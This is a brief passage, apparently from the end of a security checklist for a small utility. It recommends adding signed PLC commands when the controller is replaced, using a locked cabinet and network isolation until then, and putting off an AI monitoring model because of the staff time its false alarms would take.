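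7. Add signed commands when the PLC is due for replacement. Until then, a locked cabinet and a small network around the old PLC offer some of the same protection for less work.

A small utility can put off adding an AI model that monitors the agent until after all of these, because it has few people to investigate the model's false alarms.
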